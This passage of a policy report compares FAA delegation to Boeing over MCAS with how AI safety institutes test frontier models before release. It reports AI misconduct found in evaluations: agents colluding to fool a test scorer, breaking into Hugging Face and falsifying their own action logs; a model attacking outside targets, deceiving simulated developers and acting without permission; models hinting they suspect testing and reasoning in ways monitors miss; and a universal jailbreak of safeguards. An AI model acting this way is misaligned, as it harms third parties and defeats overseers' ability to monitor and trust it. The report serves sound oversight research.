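Other evidence supports the survey. The FAA's Boeing office interviewed unit members and made a formal finding about undue pressure, which required corrective action. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also reported signs of undue pressure. After the crashes, an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, The Air Current reported in 2024.

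It's much harder to show that pressure changed what happened with MCAS. The committee documented four instances in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests on the MAX, including the 2013 agreement to play down MCAS and the silence about the simulator test. It conceded that not all four instances broke FAA rules or guidance. In the episodes described here, unit members agreed with a decision, kept information inside the company or lost an argument with colleagues. The committee did not show that any of them kept quiet because of a manager's threats.

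Boeing's procedures could explain some of the silence more simply than pressure does. A unit member with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside the ODA. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only to clarify one of the FAA's documented methods for showing compliance, and the member then had to send the ODA a summary of the conversation. A member who felt no pressure could have followed these rules and never told the FAA that MCAS relied on one sensor. The pressure on unit members was real and dangerous, but no one has proven that it contributed to these two accidents.

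### Thin expertise inside the FAA

Boeing's ODA employed about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office had to make the findings the FAA had not delegated, audit the ODA and cover five families of aircraft, with two technical staff assigned to each family. Some of the engineers were new and had little experience of certification.

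Supervising work takes fewer people than doing it, so the ratio of 1,500 to 45 is less worrying than it sounds. Two technical staff per aircraft is a better reason to worry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists involved in the MAX, and that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the programme. It did not claim that the FAA had handed over the MCAS documents because it lacked people to read them, but it recommended having enough experienced engineers that a shortage would never force such a decision.

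The FAA was especially short of specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. It needed this expertise most because Boeing's safety case relied on pilots diagnosing a strange fault within four seconds. A specialist might have asked what evidence supported that figure.

Hiring more experts would not have fixed everything, since the FAA sometimes ignored the ones it had. Career officials told the House committee about cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, including one involving lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much and 49 percent believed safety concerns would not be addressed.

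The committee called the result "regulatory capture". The overruling of specialists is the kind of evidence that would support that charge, but the 787 case did not involve MCAS. The FAA's approval of MCAS can be explained without capture, because officials who did not understand the system could have approved it in good faith.

### What aviation's safety record can show

There is a good case for delegation. American regulators have relied on it for decades, and most other aviation authorities use it too. When Hart submitted his team's findings, he noted that the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. On US airlines, one passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years. Even the House committee acknowledged significant advances in aviation safety over the previous two decades. If letting manufacturers do much of the checking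 regularly produced dangerous aircraft, there would have been more crashes.

The FAA also has no obvious alternative. It would need to find hundreds of experienced engineers to take back the work of Boeing's ODA, and many of them already work for Boeing. Javier de Luis, an MIT aeronautics lecturer who served on the later expert panel, lost his sister in one of the MAX crashes, but he still told senators that delegation "of some sort is here with us forever" (transcript in Cantwell, 2024, *Opening Statement*). In his view, the FAA can't be the world's leading expert on every new technology, but it needs people who can talk to the experts and understand how their work affects safety.

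De Luis also thought that if enough people had seen the MCAS design, somebody would have objected to a system that could crash an aircraft when one sensor failed. Cantwell replied that whistleblowers had raised the problem and nobody had listened. The emails from 2015 and 2016 support both of them. People at Boeing noticed the weakness, but they raised it with colleagues who had reasons to dismiss it, and no one told the FAA.

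The safety record shows that a country can delegate heavily and still have very few crashes, but not that delegation made flying safer, because engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades. The record is also weak evidence about the form of delegation Boeing used, the ODA scheme, which dates only from 2005. Much of the record comes from earlier, narrower arrangements.

Crashes are also too rare to give much warning. At the rate Hart cited, a new aircraft with a flaw that made it ten times as likely to crash as the average airliner would still average 250,000 to 300,000 flights per fatal accident. A regulator could lose effective oversight of a manufacturer for years while accident rates stayed very low. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash.

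### Signs of harmful dependence

The share of work a company does is a poor measure of danger. The following signs would be better indicators in another field, and an investigator could look for most of them before any accident.

1. **The regulator learns about important changes late or by chance.** An investigator could compare the date on which the company changed a product with the date on which the regulator found out.
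2. **The regulator gives up work as the risk grows.** Handing over a routine finding is harmless. Handing over a finding about a part that the company is still making more powerful is not, especially if nobody recorded why.
3. **The company may lawfully keep bad test results to itself.** The regulator then depends on the company's willingness to volunteer them, whatever its powers of inspection.
4. **Concerns stop inside the company.** If the people who check its work often raise problems with their managers but almost never with the regulator, either the procedures or the fear of reprisals may be holding them back.
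5. **The regulator's staff cannot explain the product without the company's help.** They don't need to be able to design it. They should be able to describe how its most dangerous part could fail, and which assumptions the safety case rests on.
6. **Managers overrule the regulator's own experts after the company complains.** One reversal may be correct. A pattern of them would be evidence of capture as well as dependence.

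## Who decides what the institutes may test before release

The FAA could demand Boeing's records, even if it didn't know which ones to ask for, but AISI and CAISI can't get a model without the developer's agreement. The developer also largely decides which version they get, when they get it and how much of its inner workings they can see. At times in 2026, the American government decided instead.

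### What access consists of

Access can mean anything from a login to a chatbot to a copy of everything the developer knows about a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box access:** testers send the model requests and see only what comes out.
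- **Grey-box access:** testers also get a limited view of the inside, such as the scores the model gives to each possible next word, or the numbers passing through its network as it works.
- **White-box access:** testers get the model's weights (the numbers that training sets, which make up the model itself), its architecture, its training data and the documents from its development.

The New York Times reported that developers don't tell AISI's researchers how they train the top models, so by this definition AISI doesn't have full white-box access to them.

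The three levels leave out a lot that matters in practice, including which version of the model is tested. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they work on it, and outsiders who test before release usually get one of these. The released version may behave differently.

Another question is whether the safeguards are on during testing. A commercial model refuses some dangerous requests, and separate software may block dangerous answers that it does give. Testing with these safeguards on shows whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help, while testing with them off shows what the model is able to do, which matters if somebody later steals it or finds a way around the safeguards. A thorough evaluation needs both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes how CAISI's experts probed the model's hacking skills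 using the launch version and turned to a second version, which refused less, when the first would not help.

Time and computing power also affect the result. AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt at a small hacking task, and up to 100 million on each attempt at a simulated network. The model's performance was still improving at those limits, so a tester with a smaller allowance would have underestimated how dangerous it is.

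Testers can also learn more if they see a model's internal reasoning. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI found that an automated monitor that can read this reasoning is substantially more informative than one that sees only the model's actions. A model may also write that it suspects it is being tested. GPT-5.5 did so to at least a moderate degree in 22.1 percent of the samples examined by Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, compared with 17.3 percent for an early version of GPT-5.4. Testers who see only finished answers could miss this and mistake good behaviour during a test for good behaviour in general.

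Finally, testers may lack the right to publish their findings. A private report can help the developer fix a flaw and help ministers prepare, but customers and legislators do not see it.

Developers have legitimate security reasons to limit access, and one that won't hand over its weights may simply be worried that they will be stolen. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks that outside testing creates, including model theft and stolen passwords. Google supported their work. They considered private evaluators rather than government regulators, but thieves can also steal a model from a public body. On 1 October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an update on security changes to its own evaluations and on the work that remained.

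### What the agreements promise

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The two sides would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that both agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding.

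Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Around the same time, CAISI renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment after it and other research, and they allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other parts of government can take part through a task force CAISI convenes. NIST says developers "frequently" provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The new agreements bring every major American developer into voluntary testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, though CAISI still lacks a permanent basis in law.

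Neither announcement gives the terms that would show who is in charge: how long before release a developer must provide a model, who decides whether it counts as "major", whether a developer may refuse, and who makes the final decision on publication. The word "frequently" implies that developers sometimes leave the safeguards on, but NIST does not explain who makes that choice.

The claim that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations doesn't answer these questions either. NIST did not list the models, and the total could include tests done after release or several evaluations of the same model. Most importantly, without knowing how many evaluations CAISI asked for, we can't tell whether developers agreed to every request or held back the few models that mattered most.

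AISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but again we don't have the number it could have assessed.

AISI's agreement with OpenAI, whatever its exact terms, allows the institute to publish unfavourable findings about the company's flagship model. On 28 September 2026, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Only the agreement's terms would show whether OpenAI could read the report before publication or ask for cuts.

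### GPT-5.5: a test that AISI could not finish

Before OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, it gave both AISI and CAISI two versions of the model, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer hacking requests. This was more access than developers usually give.

AISI's results made the safeguards important. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI thought the model might therefore be able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once inside them. OpenAI still planned to offer the model to the public, relying on its safeguards to block the worst uses.

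AISI's experts then attacked the safeguards. After six hours they had a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on many different requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI made several changes in response, and AISI tried to check them. But the version it received had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model.

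OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns in which outside experts it had hired or invited attacked the safeguards. Its final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that those campaigns had found and verified. This is reassuring about those attacks, but OpenAI does not claim that they included AISI's jailbreak, which was the one known to defeat everything.

OpenAI set the limits of the test by choosing the versions, supplying the malicious requests and picking the launch date. The configuration problem was probably an accident, but only OpenAI could decide whether to wait while somebody fixed it. AISI could object only by stating its position, and OpenAI's own document records that AISI could not verify the final version. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after AISI broke them, but there is no sign that the test changed the decision to release or the date.

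### Mythos Preview: one institute inside, others outside

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in the same month and restricted it to selected organisations. AISI was reportedly the only government body outside the United States to get access. Britain was also negotiating for its banks and other companies to get supervised access through the institute, according to *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026), a report from Crowdfund Insider, a minor trade outlet.

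Other European agencies got less access. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, talked to Anthropic and learned something about how the model worked, but could not test it directly. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* also reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not comment, and that the magazine got no answer on whether the AI Office had received the model. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States feared they had fallen behind.

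Anthropic decided who got Mythos. AISI had little to object to, and a body that Anthropic left out, such as the BSI, had no right to demand a copy. AISI found that Mythos was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack, in three of ten attempts. That finding can't have been the reason for the restriction, because Anthropic had already judged the model too dangerous for general release. The finding was more useful to the British government, whose AI minister, Narayan, confirmed that the institute had already acted on what it found.

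Defenders of voluntary cooperation can fairly count this as a success. Britain got Mythos without having the power to demand it, probably because Anthropic respected AISI's testers. But on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first, while comparable American organisations got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

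The White House's request to hold models back from AISI, which became public three weeks later, is a likely explanation. Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays both Politico's report and a British official's confirmation. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of September. Either American agencies had already finished with Astra, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

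The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Indian Express reported that by the next day AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models.

The September interruption was the second of the year. The June export-control directive had cut off access to two Anthropic models for all non-Americans, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

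Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that any UK strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". The reversal in October makes his conclusion look too strong, but Britain could only ask for that reversal.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: access after the launch

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro began with a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies pledged to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. (The press accounts of the dispute put the summit in February, which is wrong.)

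Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and within days made it available to all free users. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release, and described internal evaluations. The next day, a Google product head said the company had published no report because the release was "experimental". According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether AISI had been involved.

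A short model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, appeared 22 days after the release. Google replaced it on 28 April with a 17-page version that mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

The answer came only in late August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI". Google did not say in that reply when AISI did its checks, but it told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March.

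It's less clear that Google broke its pledge by sharing the model late. The letter relied on the part of the pledge about openness, and the stronger complaint is that Google took five months to state whether a government institute had been involved. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the letter asked Google to name the government bodies that test each future model and to give the exact dates. It also asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release.

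Google limited AISI's testing by choosing when AISI got the model. AISI had no formal way to delay the launch, and journalists and members of both Houses of Parliament had to establish the basic facts. AISI's test results could not have changed the March release because AISI did not yet have the model. They might have influenced the final version that Google launched later, but Google has not described any such change.

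According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had kept from AISI before launch. If Google's account is correct, this had already happened 17 months earlier.

### Why developers cooperate without a certificate

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the FAA and must supply the evidence to get one. If a test fails because the maker sent the wrong part, the maker has to wait for its certificate. By contrast, when AISI received a faulty version of GPT-5.5, the missing test result did not delay the model's release.

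A similar rule for AI would probably have helped with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it was obvious what was missing. It would have helped less with a problem like Boeing's simulator test, which the FAA never heard about. It also would not have helped the BSI, because when a developer withholds a model from the general public, a foreign regulator has no general release to approve.

Developers have reasons to cooperate without compulsion, one of which is that the institutes can help them. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the American institute's "wide expertise" when his company signed in 2024. In 2026, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government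 to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The benefit is real, though companies also tend to be polite about new government partners. AISI found a serious hole in GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI would much rather learn about it from AISI than through criminal misuse.

Developers also care about their reputations, but embarrassment usually comes after a launch, so it is a poor way to get a model tested beforehand. Public pressure eventually got an answer from Google, but by then the model had been available to the public for five months.

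A third reason is fear of legislation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the 2024 agreements came during a push for regulation that included a controversial bill in California. The May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order to require reviews before release. That timing is weak evidence, since companies rarely negotiate such agreements in a day. But developers plausibly offer access partly to make a legal requirement look unnecessary. If so, they have less reason to offer it when a government stops threatening to legislate. In February 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, there were reports that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI, but nobody has shown that the two are connected.

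These incentives explain why developers usually let the institutes test their models. They are weakest when a test would delay a launch or when the developer's own government objects. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without waiting for AISI to check the repair, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI although it had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the institute. An institute is most valuable in these cases, because a developer that expects a test to go smoothly has little to lose by allowing it.

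### The evidence that is missing

Publishing the agreements, with commercial secrets removed, would settle part of the argument. Readers could see whether a developer has promised to provide every major model or only those it selects, how much notice the institute gets, and whether the developer may review or delay publication of the institute's findings. A clause that lets a developer refuse without giving a reason would support the critics, while a firm commitment to provide every model for a minimum testing period would support the defenders, even if no court could enforce it.

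Agreements show only what the parties promised, so the institutes would also need to keep a record of what happened. For each major model, it could list:

1. the date on which the institute asked for the model and the date on which it arrived;
2. the version, the state of the safeguards and the level of access;
3. whether the institute tested the version that the developer released, including any repairs;
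4. any refusal or delay, who was responsible for it and the reason they gave;
5. any change to the product or the launch date that followed from the test.

The fourth item matters most for the question of drift, because it would separate the developers' own refusals from Washington's.

The public record is too patchy to show a trend. AISI did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release in March 2025, got GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, and tested GPT-6 Astra in time. These are the cases journalists noticed, and journalists notice refusals more readily than tests that go to plan. AISI's 30 assessments and CAISI's 40 may include dozens of uneventful ones. The institutes could publish much of the record of these assessments without a new law, unless their agreements forbid it.

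## Who runs the tests and who supplies the facts

An institute that has access to a model can test it, but the developer has usually tested it far more and knows things about it that no test would show. So even an institute with good access may produce only a small part of the evidence and have to trust the developer for much of the rest.

### One release, sorted by who ran the tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's scale of hacking ability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) is long and fairly frank about the model's faults, so it is a good place to see where safety evidence comes from.

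In the table below, each test or set of tests with its own heading and results in the card's main text is one entry, credited to whoever ran it. Results that OpenAI breaks down in several ways count once. Tests that OpenAI ran using an outsider's questions are credited to OpenAI, because it produced the scores.

| Subject | OpenAI | Private outside evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
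| Everyday safety, resistance to manipulation, health, accuracy | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Alignment (whether the model does what people intend) | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| How well monitors can detect misbehaviour | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Biological and chemical capabilities | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Hacking capabilities | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability to do AI research | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **56** | **6** | **2** |

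OpenAI ran 56 of the 64 entries. AISI ran both government entries, and the main text contains no result from CAISI. OpenAI does not say which private evaluators it paid, so the middle column may mix paid and unpaid work.

The count is crude. A quiz about laboratory protocols counts as much as a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, and four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards share one entry because OpenAI reports their work together. AISI's two entries contain six separate tests, but even if we count those individually and don't split OpenAI's entries, the government share stays below 10 percent.

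### What the release rested on

OpenAI gives two main grounds for releasing Astra. The first is that its safeguards were good enough. The company's leadership decided this after a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group, which had a fuller report than the public one. The second is that OpenAI's alignment tests suggested Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security and safety restrictions. These results made OpenAI confident in releasing Astra even though the company had itself found that the model's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

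The largest of those alignment tests replayed 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's own employees had once given to its models. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them, compared with 73 for Sol. Outsiders would find this test hard to repeat because the tasks come from inside the company. OpenAI also judged misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and it found that Astra's reasoning is shorter and gives less away, so some of the drop may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further and argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. OpenAI cautions that its monitoring has limits.

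The card contains no outside evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that Astra falls short of the company's High threshold for the ability to improve AI systems. All five tests behind that conclusion were OpenAI's own, including one in which Astra solved 78 percent of a set of debugging problems from the company's research.

Private evaluators did more on safeguards. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reported that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol. In April, AISI was unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and the card includes no AISI result on Astra's. The public can therefore compare OpenAI's claims about Astra's safeguards with those of other private organisations, but not with a government's.

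A developer's test results for its own product are sometimes more alarming than an outside laboratory's, as OpenAI's were for Astra. OpenAI's staff watched the model find previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and turn them into working attacks without expert help. Irregular, a private security laboratory, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI put the model in its most dangerous category.

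Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's numbers hold up when outsiders repeat its tests. Astra scored 55.8 percent when OpenAI tested it on 322 questions, supplied by SecureBio, about troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored 57.8 percent in SecureBio's own run of what appears to be the same test, which excluded the questions Astra refused. Relying on a developer's tests is a problem mainly because the developer chooses what to test, and less because it may misreport the results.

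### What AISI found when it chose the question

After other models had attacked real open-source software projects, AISI wrote a new test to see whether Astra would attack people who had nothing to do with the hacking exercise it was given. The exercise was difficult, earlier attempts at it had failed, and an internet connection seemed to be open by accident. Other AI models simulated all the tools and outside systems, so nothing Astra did could reach a real target.

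It did so in 60 of 499 runs, about 12 percent, when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed. In some of these runs it tried to deceive the simulated developers of the outside software. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but in 27 percent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, sometimes even after recognising that they were automated.

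OpenAI had run a similar test. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to touch. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that a score of zero on two planted targets doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI's test confirmed this.

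AISI published more on 28 September, 25 days after the release. According to The Next Web, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. This reverses the order of the two models in OpenAI's test and bears directly on OpenAI's second ground for release, that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. The card included AISI's 12 percent figure but no figure for Sol on the same test, so readers could not have compared the two models on the day of the release.

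At least part of the reversal has an innocent explanation. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so it may complete more of the attacks it starts, and a count of completed attacks measures skill as well as willingness. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, AISI's result would be much less worrying. AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. It also noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before doing something they weren't permitted to do.

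Some of what AISI found was good for OpenAI. In a simulated AI company, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research without being told to.

In its other entry, on monitoring, AISI measured how hard a maths problem Astra can solve without writing out any reasoning, using the time a person would need as the scale. Astra could solve problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 for Sol. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less a monitor has to read. AISI also found that Astra could follow an instruction about the form of its own reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. OpenAI's version of this test gave lower figures, 60.9 and 16.1 percent for reasoning of moderate length, but a similarly large increase, so AISI confirmed a finding that was unfavourable to the company.

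### What the testers could not do alone

In its monitoring tests, AISI did not manage to try Astra on the long, many-step tasks where evading a monitor would matter most. It said limited time had kept its analysis from going deeper. It made no claim about whether Astra can evade a monitor.

AISI also warned that the maths result might be too high if Astra's training data included the problems. Someone with that data could check, but developers reportedly keep their training methods from AISI, so it can only raise the possibility. AISI also intends to monitor hacking tests by reading the summaries of a model's reasoning that OpenAI's system provides, but up to 80 percent of those summaries were missing on long simulated attacks.

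Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and could read its reasoning for two of them. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra also wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples, and in 50.6 percent at its highest setting. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared these figures with those of the older GPT-5.5, whose rate was 27.7 percent. Apollo concluded that, given how often Astra mentioned being evaluated and how little time there was for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

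More days of testing would have helped Apollo and AISI, and a government could pay for the extra staff to use them. But a government could not buy the training records or an earlier model's hidden reasoning, which only OpenAI has.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best account of what outsiders get from a developer comes from an investigation of a July 2026 incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR is a nonprofit, but a government institute investigating the same incident would have faced the same obstacles.

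The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

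OpenAI supplied nearly everything the investigators used. It gave them the messages, about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, conversations with nine of its researchers, and about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI asked for. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or OpenAI's planned fixes would, and a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's own systems.

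Within those limits, METR could partly check whether its records were complete. OpenAI had first given it about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR objected that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a much broader set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the records for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the records, but a company that wanted to hide an agent would have had to remove it consistently from both.

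Other things METR had to accept or leave open:

- It could not question the main model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI had locked it away and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- It could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It had to ask for data and wait.
- OpenAI attested that the records were unredacted. METR saw no sign that they weren't.
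- Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 records. The falsifications were small and obvious, but METR could not rule out better ones that it had missed.

The records were so long that the team also had to rely on AI to read most of them. It used Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent or so of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors by Sol and thought it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

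OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that the public version omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

In a footnote, METR's investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls they made in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. This is the best evidence so far for the critics' claim that a tester who needs a company's goodwill will hesitate to press it hard. The disclosure concerns wording and emphasis rather than a buried finding, and METR is a nonprofit, not a government institute. But AISI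 and CAISI need goodwill for the same reason, and they could be making the same calculations without disclosing them.

METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix it. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One reader of the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for openness. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations.

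An institute avoids some of these problems when it runs the agents itself, as AISI did in 122 runs in July 2026, because it already has the record of what they did. It can also decide what to look for after seeing something odd. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, citing an AISI incident report. But an institute can't learn from its own runs what happened during a company's training or inside a company's network.

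### Facts that nobody asks for

METR knew about the attack because Hugging Face had announced it. An institute is worse off when only the developer knows about an incident. OpenAI learned of the Medicare portal breach in August 2026 and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later.

Some delay is reasonable because a company needs time to work out what happened, and a hasty report may be wrong. But the company alone decided how much delay was reasonable. An institute could not have learned of the breach by testing a model, however many staff it had. Similarly, the FAA, however skilled, could not have discovered a simulator result about MCAS that Boeing had not disclosed.

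### How much assurance this adds up to

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, offer a yardstick. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an outsider can be in the result of an audit:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about one system.
- **Level 2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
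- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less for granted. At Level 4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR or Apollo, which would get more work if companies followed the paper's advice. The scale is still useful because it separates the quality of a test from how much confidence the test justifies.

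AISI's work on Astra fits Level 1. Its tests were inventive, but they covered only one model, and AISI depended on OpenAI for time and context. METR got some of what Level 2 requires, including internal records and interviews with staff, but only for one incident and only on the agreed questions. Neither AISI nor METR came close to being able to rule out deception by OpenAI, which is uncomfortable even if nobody suspects any. The FAA couldn't rule out deception at Boeing either, even though it had a legal right to the files.

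Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, not merely confirm the company's. A 2026 pilot made this safer by preventing Google from seeing the evaluator's prompts. Keeping questions secret makes them useful for longer, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them, even unintentionally if they end up in its data. The arrangement could also let a government test for dangers its intelligence agencies know about without telling a company what they know.

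Hiding the prompts only keeps the evaluator's information from the company, but most of the difficulties with Astra and Hugging Face came from information that the company had and the evaluator lacked. It also would not stop a model like Astra from suspecting that it was being tested.

### The likeness to aviation, and the difference

AI testing closely resembles aviation certification in one respect, because the company being examined produces most of the evidence. Boeing ran the tests and wrote the safety assessment for MCAS, and OpenAI ran seven-eighths of the tests on Astra. In both cases, outsiders saw mainly what the company had chosen to measure, and the most important context stayed in internal documents.

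At Boeing, an ODA unit member accepted the evidence for the FAA as a legal finding, but no government official accepted OpenAI's evidence about Astra in that sense. AISI contributed two entries to a document that it did not write and did not have to approve.

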